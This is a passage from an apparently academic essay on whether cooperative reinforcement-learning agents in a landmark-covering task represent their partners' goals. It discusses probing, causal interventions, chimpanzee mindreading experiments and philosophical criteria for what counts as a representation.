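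Partner A is still heading to landmark 1, so a successful intervention would make the two agents meet there and leave landmark 2 uncovered. An edit that only made the agent generally worse at the task would rarely cause this specific failure. Because the agent has no memory, each edit lasts for one time step, so the researcher would have to repeat it at every step as the episode runs. The researcher should measure where the agent goes, rather than the output of a second probe.

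At least two comparisons are necessary. The first is with edits of the same size in randomly chosen planes. The second is needed because Matiisen and colleagues could also decode the agent's own destination from the same layer. If the plane overlaps with the directions that carry this information, the edit might change the agent's choice directly. The researcher could test this by restricting the edit to the part of the plane at right angles to those directions and checking whether the effect remains.

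In the removal test, the researcher would set the plane's coordinates to their average throughout a new set of episodes. If the agent relies on what the probe reads, it should cover fewer landmarks and collide more often than when the researcher does the same to random planes.

A clear effect in both tests would establish the use claim for that state. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it, because the first hidden layer probably contains enough information to reconstruct all 14 inputs. After an edit, the second layer could still respond to the partner's real position through other directions. Similarly, changing the labels in Prakash and colleagues' experiment had little effect until the researchers held the second copy fixed.

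### When the probe is at fault

An intervention can also fail because the probe has picked a direction that the network doesn't use, even though the network uses the same information elsewhere. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace one cause to how researchers fit the probe. For probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth, they compared ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared error, with ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights.

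Suppose we describe activity by a set of uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on a direction *v* is then

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the activity along *v* and the target *f*, *σ*ᵥ² is the variance of that activity, *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary least squares sets *λ* to zero. In a finite sample, a direction that has nothing to do with the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about *σ*ᵥ*σ*_f/√*n*. Dividing by *σ*ᵥ² gives a weight of about *σ*_f/(*σ*ᵥ√*n*), which grows as the direction's variation shrinks. The probe can therefore give most of its weight to directions along which the activity hardly changes. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below *λ*/*n*, so these weights stay small.

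Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They copied a direction's coordinate from one person to another, such as from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s, and checked whether the model's estimate of the decade changed to match. Copying the coordinate along the least-squares direction left the average squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Using the best ridge direction reduced it to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which looks for the most effective direction by trying interventions, reduced it to 6.4. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from the one this search found, while the least-squares direction was 85 degrees from it.

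Testing the probe on new people would have exposed the problem here, because the least-squares probe did much worse on them. Testing on new data would not have exposed it in the other network they studied, a small language model trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. There, the probe predicted how likely each state was. On new sequences, the least-squares probe's squared error was less than a tenth of the best ridge probe's, but steering along the least-squares probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output. This is close to a real example of the unit with no outgoing connections.

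The result gives researchers a reason to doubt failed interventions, including the blogger's edits to the grid agent, as well as successful probes. But Emneby and colleagues' theory covers probes that predict a continuous quantity, and they leave probes that choose between categories, such as landmarks, to future work. They also don't claim that a penalty guarantees that a probe will find directions the network uses.

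They also recommend choosing the penalty that gives the best result under intervention. In their experiments, this meant choosing among about a dozen candidates, all fitted only for decoding, so the selection alone could hardly have produced the effect. Anyone who applies this advice to the landmark agents should still choose the penalty with one set of episodes and test the effect on another.

### When an intervention wakes a dormant pathway

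Intervention can also mislead in the opposite direction, by producing an effect through a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues (2024) gave this warning, which Emneby and colleagues discuss. Such an effect can occur in a network with just three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units are *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*, and the output is 2*b* + *c*. The output always equals *x*, and this value comes from *c* alone, because *a* has no outgoing connection and *b*, which has one, is always zero.

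Suppose we copy the coordinate along the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the run with *x* = 5. The interchange succeeds even though this direction does not normally carry the input to the output. It uses information from *a*, which does not affect the output, to activate *b*, which is normally zero. Interchanging *a* alone or *b* alone would not have changed the output.

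Emneby and colleagues answer that they limited the risk by copying only values that the other input really produces. That doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the coordinate copied in the three-unit network also meets this condition, yet no input produces the resulting state, in which *b* is 2. The paper's test of the individual directions that make up each probe is better evidence. Interchanging the directions one at a time, the researchers found that most of the ridge probe's weight was on directions that changed the output.

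Prakash and colleagues have a different answer. They got the same results from swapping the model's entire state at the colon as from swapping a few selected directions. A complete state copied from a real run can't combine parts that could never occur together, although it may still fit badly with the rest of the story.

That remedy isn't available for the first hidden layer of the landmark agents, where interchanging everything is uninformative. But 4,000 episodes of 25 steps give 100,000 recorded states for each agent. A researcher could keep only the edits that leave the layer close to one of these states and check whether the effect remains.

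### When the match is too flexible

Causal abstraction requires a rule for matching the algorithm's variables to the network's activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, a rule of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

With the landmark agents, for example, an unlimited rule could reconstruct the agent's observation from its hidden activity, compute where the partner is going, and calculate which landmark the agent should choose if the partner were going elsewhere. It could then replace the hidden activity with a pattern that makes the agent move to that landmark. The experiment would score perfectly even if the agent had never taken its partner's destination into account, because the rule would have done that computation. Intervening therefore doesn't remove the difficulty that unlimited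 probes raised in the previous section.

Researchers can rule out this trick by restricting the rule, usually to linear directions. But this assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and interventions that succeed under a restricted rule don't prove that assumption in general. In practice, it helps if the rule leaves little to adjust. Prakash and colleagues copied the whole state at the colon, so they had to choose a layer but didn't have to fit any directions, and they used the algorithm to predict the wrong answer the network would give. For the landmark agents, researchers can use the probe's weights to fix the plane before running any interventions. They can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network, where it should fail.

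## Whether the state is about the other agent's goal

Suppose those interventions succeeded, and a landmark agent switched landmarks whenever a researcher edited the state the probe reads. We would know that the agent uses the state, but not what the state is about. It could be about the partner's intention, or only about the outcome the partner's movements are directed at. It could also be about the partner's next movement, the layout of the scene or the agent's own plan. These are usually correlated, so a state that tracked any one of them would help a probe predict the others.

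### The agent's own plan

The agent's own plan is a serious alternative explanation for why a partner's goal can be decoded, because Matiisen and colleagues could generally decode an agent's own destination better than its partners'. Suppose three agents always end up on three different landmarks and every arrangement is equally likely. Someone who knows nothing else will guess a given partner's landmark correctly a third of the time. Someone who knows only that our agent will take landmark 2 can rule that landmark out and will be right half the time. Knowing our agent's destination reduces the uncertainty about the partner's landmark from 1.58 bits to 1 bit.

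This calculation isn't in the paper, but its result matches the low end of the 50 to 70% accuracy reported there. A linear probe could reach 50% by giving a low score to the landmark our agent is heading for and similar scores to the other two, even if the hidden state contained nothing about the partner.

The calculation is idealised, because the agents trained with shuffling covered all three landmarks in only 43% of episodes. Suppose that in the other 57%, two agents finished at one landmark and the third at another. Any given pair would then share a landmark in a third of those episodes, or 19% of all episodes. In the remaining 81%, the partner would finish at one of the two landmarks our agent did not take, so guessing one of the two would be right in only about 40% of all episodes.

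Landmark preferences have the opposite effect. In the unshuffled run described earlier, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered one landmark each, so agents 1 and 2 nearly always split the other two. In those episodes, agent 2's landmark can nearly always be inferred from agent 1's, whereas always guessing agent 2's favourite would be right 75% of the time. Shuffling weakened the preferences, but any that remained could have raised the accuracy of a probe that read only the agent's own plan. Reaching 70% would probably require more information, such as the partner's position, since guessing that the partner will go to the landmark nearest it is already fairly accurate.

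The plan and the partner's destination can also be correlated for different reasons. If our agent is close to landmark 2, a partner that trained alongside it may leave that landmark to our agent. Our agent's plan then predicts the partner's destination because the partner responds to our agent. Or our agent may have chosen landmark 2 because its partner was heading for landmark 1. In that case, our agent used information about its partner, but a state that records only the resulting choice is still about our agent's own plan.

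A first check would be to use the conditional probing described earlier, with the agent's own destination as the baseline, and see whether adding the hidden state improves the prediction. This check is imperfect because the agent may finish at a different landmark from the one it was heading for at the time.

### Behaviour rules that predict the same data

Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem. In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The subordinate avoided food that the dominant could see or had seen someone hide, and went for food that the dominant had not seen. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see.

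Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk disagreed. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, quotes their description of an animal that reads behaviour without attributing mental states. The animal stores specific behaviours and patterns abstracted from them, represents the statistical relations among these in a network, and can compute what others are likely to do next. Such a chimpanzee could learn that a dominant chimpanzee usually takes food when its head and body face the food with no barrier in between.

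A chimpanzee can't observe seeing directly, so it has to start from the same cues to attribute sight to the dominant. An animal with suitable rules about behaviour would do whatever a mindreader would do in the experiment. Povinelli and Vonk call this the logical problem.

Their description fits the landmark agents fairly well. The only information these agents receive about others is their positions, and training exposed the agents to the statistical relations between those positions and what happens next. An agent might have learned a rule that a landmark is usually taken if another agent is close to it and no third agent is closer. This rule would predict destinations without any state that represents a partner's goal.

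### One variable in place of many rules

In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), the psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed that an animal begins to read minds, rather than follow a collection of rules, when it treats another's state as an intervening variable that connects many observable cues to many responses. Suppose four cues indicate that a competitor can see some food, and the animal has four ways to respond. Connecting each cue directly to each response takes 4 × 4 = 16 links, while connecting them through one variable takes 4 + 4 = 8.

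Having fewer links also restricts the possible patterns of behaviour. If the strengths of successive links multiply, the total effect of cue *i* on response *j* is

$$w_{ij}=a_i b_j$$

where *a*ᵢ is the strength of the link from the cue to the variable and *b*ⱼ that of the link from the variable to the response. If a competitor's head direction affects one response twice as strongly as its distance does, it must do so for every response. Sixteen separate links could have any strengths at all.

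Economy alone is a weak reason to believe in the variable. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober explains a standard statistical score, the Akaike information criterion, which rates a model by

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid \text{best-fitting version of the model})-k$$

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. If each link counts as one parameter, the model with 16 links must make the data *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the model with eight to earn the same score. But the score estimates how well a model will predict new data. Sober points out that by this standard, a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to do better than a true one. A high score for the eight-link model would therefore not prove that the animal has the variable.

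Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, asks what data could reveal an intervening variable. Observing how often one stimulus leads to one response isn't enough, because any number of variables could lie between them. Two responses to the same stimulus are more informative. If the stimulus *S* affects responses *R*₁ and *R*₂ through separate routes, then

$$P(R_1,R_2\mid S)=P(R_1\mid S)\,P(R_2\mid S)$$

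If both responses depend on a variable that the stimulus does not fully determine, they tend to occur together even when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose the variable is on half the time, and each response occurs with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. Each response then occurs half the time. They occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

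Sober builds such a test from two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues, in which chimpanzees could steal food from a person. The chimpanzees preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. If a chimpanzee follows separate rules about visibility and noise, its choice of tunnel should be unrelated to its choice of trapdoor once we account for the stimuli. If it considers what the person will notice, choosing the opaque tunnel should make it more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor.

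Andrews objects that a behaviour reader could also connect the two choices. It could group the transparent tunnel and the noisy trapdoor as situations in which others detect it, without attributing minds to them, because detection doesn't require a mind (litmus paper detects acid). A correlation between the choices would therefore be evidence of a shared variable, but wouldn't show that the variable stands for a mental state.

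The same objection applies to a harder test the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in 1998. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour and discovers that one is opaque. It must then decide whether to beg for food from someone wearing that pair. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it seems to need the idea that the wearer can't see. Andrews replies that the chimpanzee might have learned only that wearers of those goggles can't do things.

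In a later paper with Derek Penn, Povinelli accepted a weaker standard, under which an animal attributes a mental state if it groups behaviours that look different but have the same underlying cause in the other animal into one abstract class. We can test a neural network against this standard without also settling whether the variable is specifically mental.

Sober's test doesn't carry over directly to the landmark agents, because the complete observation determines an agent's hidden activity. If the observation stays the same, nothing varies that could make two responses correlate. If a researcher describes the observation only roughly, say by which landmark the partner is nearest to, a correlation might come from details the description leaves out. But a researcher can change the candidate variable directly, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. If that variable replaces many separate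 rules linking cues to behaviours, one edit to it should change every behaviour that depends on it, and the change in each behaviour should be the same whichever cue produced the state.

### Goals without intentions

A state that passed this test could still represent several things other than an intention. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) distinguish tracking something from representing it. They imagine Sinéad, who has no concept of toxins but avoids food that smells foul. By representing odours, she tracks toxicity within limits. Similarly, a landmark agent could track its partner's goal by representing only which landmark the partner is nearest to.

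Butterfill and Apperly ask what someone would need to represent to track others' perceptions and beliefs without representing them as such. They start with the functional definition of a goal given earlier, which doesn't mention a mind. In its simplest version, an outcome is the function of some movements if movements of the same type produced it in the past and the present ones occur partly for that reason.

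Reinforcement learning gives a landmark agent's movements a history of this kind, since actions that led to more reward became more likely. But the agents received reward for how well the whole group covered the landmarks, so the function of moving towards landmark 1 might be to cover that landmark or to cover all three. A probe trained with final landmarks as labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because the group's goal is the same in every episode.

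It is doubtful whether the partner has an intention at all. On the account of intentions mentioned at the start, an intention is part of a plan that organises what an agent does over time. The partner's network has no memory, so it computes each acceleration afresh and can't carry a decision over to the next step. Its behaviour may be consistent because the same landmark remains the best choice as the partner gets closer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore attribute more to the partner than the experiment supports when they define an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark.

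John Michael and Wayne Christensen argued in *Flexible goal attribution in early mindreading* (2016) that the minimal account of goals is inadequate. One difficulty is that identifying an agent's goal sometimes requires knowing what the agent believes. *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2016) gives the example of Ayesha, who wants chocolate and wrongly believes it is behind a red screen when it is behind a green one. An observer who ignores her mistake will expect someone who wants chocolate to go to the green screen, and so will misidentify her goal when she goes to the red one.

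They reply that an observer can take the mistake into account without representing beliefs. In their theory, an agent registers an object at the place where it last encountered the object, and acts as if the object were still there. The observer can plan the action as if the chocolate were where Ayesha registers it. They suggest that people do something similar, using the processes that plan their own movements. These processes generate expectations about how an observed action will unfold, and when the expectations are wrong, the observer's representation of the supposed goal weakens.

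The landmark task can't show whether an agent does anything like this, because every agent receives the correct positions of all the landmarks. A researcher could instead give one partner false coordinates for landmark 1, so that it moves towards an empty spot. If our agent's state tracks only movement or position, it should indicate whichever landmark lies near the partner's path. Our agent would need evidence of the partner's error to identify landmark 1 as the goal, and its current observations don't provide any.

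Butterfill and Apperly also describe how an observer could track preferences. After repeatedly seeing someone reach for a ball when a teddy was available, the observer expects the same choice again. Unshuffled landmark agents may have learned something similar about partners that nearly always took the same landmark. Such a state would be about a partner's habits, and would lead to the wrong prediction when the partner pursued a different goal.

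### Properties of the landmark

The state might not be about the partner. Nanay, in *Vicarious Representation*, describes a form of social thinking that attributes properties to objects rather than mental states to agents. In his example, he sees a tiger from behind a reinforced window as it approaches his neighbour, who is unaware of it. He represents the tiger as something she should run away from. This property makes sense only in relation to the neighbour, but attributing it to the tiger doesn't involve attributing any thought or perception to her.

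Nanay explains the food competition in the same way. The subordinate represents one piece of food as something the dominant could eat and another as something it could not, and takes the second. He also cites experiments by Povinelli in which chimpanzees begged from people whether or not the people seemed able to see them, even people with buckets over their heads. If chimpanzees had a single variable for what others can see, we might expect it to guide begging as well as competition. The begging results make an explanation based on what the dominant could do with the food more attractive, although they might also reflect differences between the tasks.

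A landmark agent could likewise represent landmark 1 as available to partner A. Nanay calls such a property "other-centered" because one can't fully specify it without mentioning the other agent. The agent could instead represent the landmark as unavailable to itself, a self-centered property that needs no reference to A. This would be enough for choosing a landmark, and it fits Matiisen and colleagues' suggestion that an agent needs to know only whether its intended landmark will be free.

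We can distinguish these possibilities by having partners A and B swap goals. Suppose A was heading for landmark 1 and B for landmark 2. After the swap, landmark 3 is still the free one, so a state that records which landmarks are available to our agent should stay the same, while a state about A's goal should change. Our agent should choose landmark 3 in either case, so we can't tell from its choice whether it distinguishes A's goal from B's. A researcher could change the task to make the difference matter, for instance by penalizing collisions with A more heavily than collisions with B.

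### Tests that separate the candidates

Other tests also use situations in which the hidden state would differ depending on which candidate it tracks. For each of the three candidates, the table shows what a probe should predict about the partner's destination if the hidden state tracks only that candidate. It assumes that the agent has a memory and has had time to observe its partner.

| Situation | The partner's nearest landmark | The partner's goal | Our agent's own plan |
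|---|---|---|---|
| The partner passes landmark 2 on its way to landmark 1 | Switches to landmark 2 for a time | Stays on landmark 1 | Changes only if our agent's plan does |
| The partner turns back from landmark 1 and makes for landmark 2 | Switches once landmark 2 is nearer | Switches soon after the turn | Changes only if our agent's plan does |
| The partner and our agent make for the same landmark | Names it once the partner is nearest to it | Names it | Rules it out |

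In the second test, the candidates' predictions can differ for several steps. If landmark 1 is at 0 on a line and landmark 2 is at 10, a partner might walk from 8 towards landmark 1, turn at 3 and go back to landmark 2. After the turn, a state that tracks the nearest landmark will still indicate landmark 1 until the partner passes 5 on the way back. A state that tracks the goal should change shortly after the turn, once the agent has seen evidence of it. Training a probe on final landmarks makes landmark 2 the correct label at every step, so a state that correctly identified the partner's first goal would be scored as wrong.

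The original landmark agents can't be fully tested this way because they have no memory of how a partner has moved. The two-agent grid with memory would be a better first test case.

An experiment can separate an agent's goal from its next step by making its past movements a misleading guide. Nanay describes experiments in which one-year-olds watched a small circle go around an obstacle to reach a larger one. After the obstacle disappeared, they looked longer when the small circle made the same detour than when it went straight, which suggests that the detour surprised them. An observer that tracked only movements should expect the detour again, while one that tracked the outcome should expect the direct route. Nanay thinks the infants represented the obstacle as something for the circle to go around, so they need not have attributed a mental state to the circle.

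One could do the same with a partner in the grid by blocking a corridor, recording how the agent's state responds to the detour, and then opening the corridor. Varying the evidence for a single goal would also help. A partner might approach landmark 1 from the left or the right, or wait beside it while another agent moves away. If the state stands for the goal, it should be similar in all these cases and have a similar effect on the agent's choice.

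Each of these tests could still succeed because of a correlation nobody has considered, so a researcher also needs to edit the network's state for the partner's goal. The edit should change that state from "landmark 1" to "landmark 2" without changing our agent's own destination, as decoded by a separate probe. If our agent's destination then changes in a later layer or at a later step, the information about the partner was not just a copy of the agent's plan. The researcher should hold the plan fixed only at the point of the edit, because fixing it afterwards too would prevent the agent from changing course even if it chooses its landmark based on its partner's goal.

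A researcher could also make the opposite edit, changing the agent's own destination without editing the state that supposedly represents the partner's goal. If that state then changes in the next layer to match the new destination, before the partner has moved, it may depend on the agent's own plan. The change might also reflect a prediction that the partner will give way, so the researcher should repeat the test with partners that never give way.

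Sheldon agents, which always go to the same landmark, are partners of that kind. Matiisen and colleagues used them to test how well the trained agents adapted to unfamiliar partners, but the paper reports no decoding from those episodes, so the tests don't show what the hidden states were about. An agent may identify its partners' goals and still fail to reach the free landmark.

Decoding from the same episodes would help test whether a probe reads the partner's goal or relies on our agent's own plan. When our agent and a Sheldon agent head for the same landmark, a probe that relies on our agent's plan will rule out the partner's actual goal. That probe should do worse than chance, while one that reads the partner's goal should do well.

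No set of tests will exclude every alternative. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) make this point about ordinary mindreading in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*. A boy who looks for his chocolate in the blue cupboard may believe that it is there, or that it is there every day except Thursdays, and any limited number of observations fits both beliefs. Researchers can still rule out specific alternatives. For the landmark agents, the most pressing are that the state is about the agent's own plan or about the partner's nearest landmark.

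### Editing desires and beliefs

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to these edits in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They trained a network to predict which of 24 places, such as places to eat or attend class, each simulated pedestrian was going to. Each pedestrian had preferences among six categories of place and beliefs about which places were open. All the places were open, so any belief that one was closed was false.

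The network received some of the pedestrian's earlier routes and the beginning of the current one. One part estimated the pedestrian's desires and another estimated the pedestrian's beliefs. The researchers trained both parts on the true values from the simulator. A final part predicted the destination from these two estimates and a summary of the current route. A researcher could therefore edit the estimate of a desire or belief and see how the prediction changed.

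Halfway along the route, Doering and colleagues replaced the estimated desire with one for another category, and the predicted probability of places in that category rose. The average rise was about a third with a handmade desire that covered only the new category, and between 0.13 and 0.16 with an average of desires the network had estimated. The belief edits had much smaller effects. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and by 0.024 for new ones. After the researchers accounted for many routes coming from the same pedestrian, the drop was still clearly distinguishable from chance for new pedestrians, but no longer for familiar ones (*p* = 0.052).

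Doering and colleagues argue that such selective changes show more than a correlation with the training labels. But the final part of the network has no other source of information about the pedestrian's earlier routes, so it had to learn to respond to the belief estimates if they helped at all. A version of the network without these estimates predicted destinations with an accuracy within one percentage point of the full version's. The researchers take this to mean that including beliefs barely reduces accuracy, but it also suggests that the network gained almost nothing from them.

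Their comparison with the simulator is a better test of content. They edited a desire or belief in the network and recorded its new top-ranked destination. Separately, they gave the simulated pedestrian the same desire or belief and ran the simulator to get a new destination. The two destinations matched in 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the group of pedestrians, compared with about 4% for random picks. The simulator's destination was among the network's top five in 33 to 47% of cases, compared with about 21% for random picks. The top-five figures also exceeded a baseline with shuffled destinations.

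The agreement is partial, and the researchers call it "controlled counterfactual consistency" rather than full prediction of behaviour. They note that they used only simulated data and a fixed list of possible desires and beliefs, and that beliefs were harder to infer when few places were supposedly closed. Because they trained the estimates on labels for desires and beliefs, the experiment doesn't show that a network trained only to do a task would develop similar states.

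The method would still be useful for the landmark agents. A researcher could edit the agent's state to indicate that its partner is heading for landmark 2, then run a separate episode in which the partner really is heading there, and check whether the agent makes the same choice in both. The researcher couldn't run this test on Doering and colleagues' network, because it only observes pedestrians and has no destination of its own. Its estimates of their goals therefore can't actually be encoding its own plan, which is the most important possibility to rule out in the landmark agents.

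## Whether a used state is thereby a representation

The right edits to the state a probe reads could show that a landmark agent uses it, and tests in well-chosen situations could narrow down what the state tracks. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the state represents the partner's goal. Some would already have accepted the probe's success as enough. Others would object that a state can respond to one thing and cause another without representing anything, as a gun's firing pin does. Markman and Dietrich's definition of a mediating state falls between these positions, because it requires that the state be used but leaves open what it means.

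### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues divide uses of the word "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, provided the dependence isn't a coincidence. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does.

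At Level 1, the landmark agent's hidden activity clearly represents its partner's destination, and so do the 14 numbers the agent receives. The same activity also represents the partner's nearest landmark, the agent's own destination and anything else it reliably correlates with. Level 1 also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but it carries as much information about the location as it would without the glasses, because each location still produces its own pattern. Similarly, a hidden state that always swapped landmark 1 and landmark 2 would carry as much information as one that never did.

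Linear decoding is a typical Level 2 method. A researcher decides which information is relevant by choosing the labels, and which formats count as usable by choosing a linear probe. The landmark agent's decoded state qualifies at Level 2 if the partner's destination matters to the agent's task, which isn't obvious. If Matiisen and colleagues are right that an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, it may not matter which other landmark a partner takes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about what a system's task is.

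Specifying a state's task makes error possible. The fusiform face area, a part of the human brain, responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. At Level 1, it represents "a face or something like one" and is never wrong. But if its task is to help recognise other people, its response to the outlet is a misrepresentation. In the landmark task, a state that switches to landmark 2 whenever the partner passes it is wrong if its task is to anticipate the partner's destination, but not if its task is to track the partner's position. Whether there is an error therefore depends on how the researcher describes the task, which the probe can't reveal.

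When people judge the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many parts of their nervous system carry information about the dots' motion. At Level 3, only the parts that contribute to the judgement represent the direction. Researchers altered activity in the motion area MT of monkeys and the monkeys' decisions changed, which shows that MT contributes. The landmark experiment included no such intervention, so it provides no evidence at Level 3. Even a successful intervention may not settle what a state is about. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers an attempt to catch prey, yet they still debate what it represents.

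Baker and colleagues think different research projects need different concepts, so they don't regard Level 3 as more correct than Level 1. That is reasonable as long as a paper stays at one level. Matiisen and colleagues used a Level 2 method to conclude that agents model each other's intentions, and most readers would take this to mean that the agents rely on these models when they choose a landmark. Baker and colleagues notice a similar shift in neuroscience, where calling a correlation a neural code often implies that other brain regions use it.

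### Whatever one can read out

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define representation by what someone can recover from a state, whatever caused the state. Let *π* be a readout, meaning a procedure that takes a state *h* and returns a signal *s*. Then

$$h\text{ represents }s\iff s=\pi(h)$$

They want a definition that covers illusions and dreams, in which the content doesn't match what is in front of the person. Someone might see a rope and report a snake. If we take the report as the readout, the person's brain state represents a snake. It is a misrepresentation because the readout differs from the true signal, which is a rope.

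If the readout is the landmark probe, the definition implies, without further evidence, that the agent's hidden state represents whichever landmark the probe outputs. If the probe is right 60% of the time, the other 40% of cases count as misrepresentations. Onoo and colleagues also require the readout to be right about at least two inputs with different true signals, to exclude readouts that always give the same answer. A probe with random weights could easily meet this requirement somewhere in 4,000 episodes, so the definition, taken literally, doesn't require the probe to beat chance.

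Whether a state counts as a representation under this definition depends largely on the choice of readout. The definition treats a person's report and a probe's output alike, although the report depends on how the person's brain uses the state and the probe's output depends on what a researcher can extract from it. If the agent's behaviour were the readout, a state would represent a partner heading for landmark 1 only if it made the agent act accordingly, and the definition would be about as demanding as Level 3.

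Onoo and colleagues used a very powerful readout. Given a pattern of activity in an image-recognition network, they searched for an image that would produce the most similar activity. When they added enough noise to reduce the activity's correlation with the original pattern to about 0.3, they could still recover images from the lower and middle layers of one network, VGG19, and these images had a correlation above 0.9 with the original image. This shows that the layers store the image very redundantly. But the search runs the network repeatedly on candidate images, which the network never does when it recognises something, so the recovered details may play no part in recognition.

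### Harding's three criteria

Harding asks for more than a successful readout. Let *D* be a task, consisting of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and let *h*(*D*) be the pattern of activations that these inputs produce. The pattern represents a property *Z* if it meets three criteria:

1. **Information:** *h*(*D*) bears information about *Z*.
2. **Use:** The system uses this information to perform *D*.
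3. **Misrepresentation:** For an input *s* in *D*, the activation *h*(*s*) could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z*.

Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts them as the standard for when a network's activations count as representations.

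For the landmark agent, *D* would be the observations it receives, scored by reward, and *Z* would be the landmark where its partner ends up. Harding counts the information criterion as met if a probe's average penalty on new inputs is below some threshold. The landmark probe presumably meets the criterion, though she doesn't say where the threshold should be.

To test for use, she would edit *h*(*s*) so that it bears less information about *Z* but is otherwise unchanged, then check whether the output gets worse. She measures the information in a single activation by how certain a probe's prediction is. If *a* is the edit and *H* the uncertainty of a prediction, then

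$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big)>H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

must hold for every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in for the rest of the network. If a probe gives the three landmarks probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, its uncertainty is 0.92 bits. An edit that leaves it undecided between all three raises this to 1.58 bits.

Harding includes every plausible probe because the network may not read the state the way any one probe does. She suggests considering only linear probes and excluding any probe larger than an equally successful one of the same type. But she regards the question of which probes are plausible as open.

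A probe's certainty doesn't depend on whether its prediction is right, so a probe that assigns 80% probability to the wrong landmark finds as much information as one that assigns 80% to the right one. This fits the misrepresentation criterion, which concerns states that are informative but wrong. In Harding's example, a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it processes "waltzes" as a verb. She calls an activation incorrect if it leads the rest of the network to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. Nobody has tested the landmark agents for such errors, or tested whether they use the information the probe decodes.

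### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the third. In Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient. The causal condition excludes much of what a state happens to carry information about. A map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had available, but it doesn't represent those inks, because the owner's navigation has nothing to do with ink.

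Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should help explain why a system fails. Yetman replies that a representation explains neither success nor failure by itself. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a kind of representation, although nobody can know something false.

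The map examples show that success is a poor measure of accuracy, but Harding's criterion doesn't use it as one. She requires only that errors be possible, and says that they typically, though not always, make performance worse. The driver's map meets her criterion because it misrepresents everything except the highways. Knowledge is a harder case, but a belief that amounts to knowledge could presumably have been false if the world had been different. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria for beliefs in language models and raises a milder objection, that the misrepresentation criterion is redundant for that purpose. Every belief could meet the criterion even if this objection is right.

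The possibility of error matters for the landmark agent because more than one content can satisfy Yetman's conditions. Suppose the hidden state always indicates the landmark nearest to the partner, and the agent uses it to avoid landmarks that the partner will take. The state carries information about the partner's position and destination, and it lets the agent behave sensibly in relation to both, so it seems to represent both. But when the partner passes landmark 2 on its way to landmark 1, the state indicates landmark 2, which is correct if the state represents the partner's position and wrong if it represents the destination. Deciding which it represents requires a standard of correctness, which Harding takes from the task.

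Yetman objects to tying representations to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, so a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks. One could test whether the landmark agent's state does this by giving the agent a new task, such as joining its partner instead of avoiding it. The agent would need more training, and the researcher would have to check that it used the old state and didn't learn a new one.

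### What training gives a state the function of doing

The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines representations as internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that take part in internal processes serving some task or function. As Harding explains, Shea calls a robust behaviour a "task function" if natural selection or learning has stabilised it. In Shea's account, a state's content comes from the correlation that helps explain how the system performs this function.

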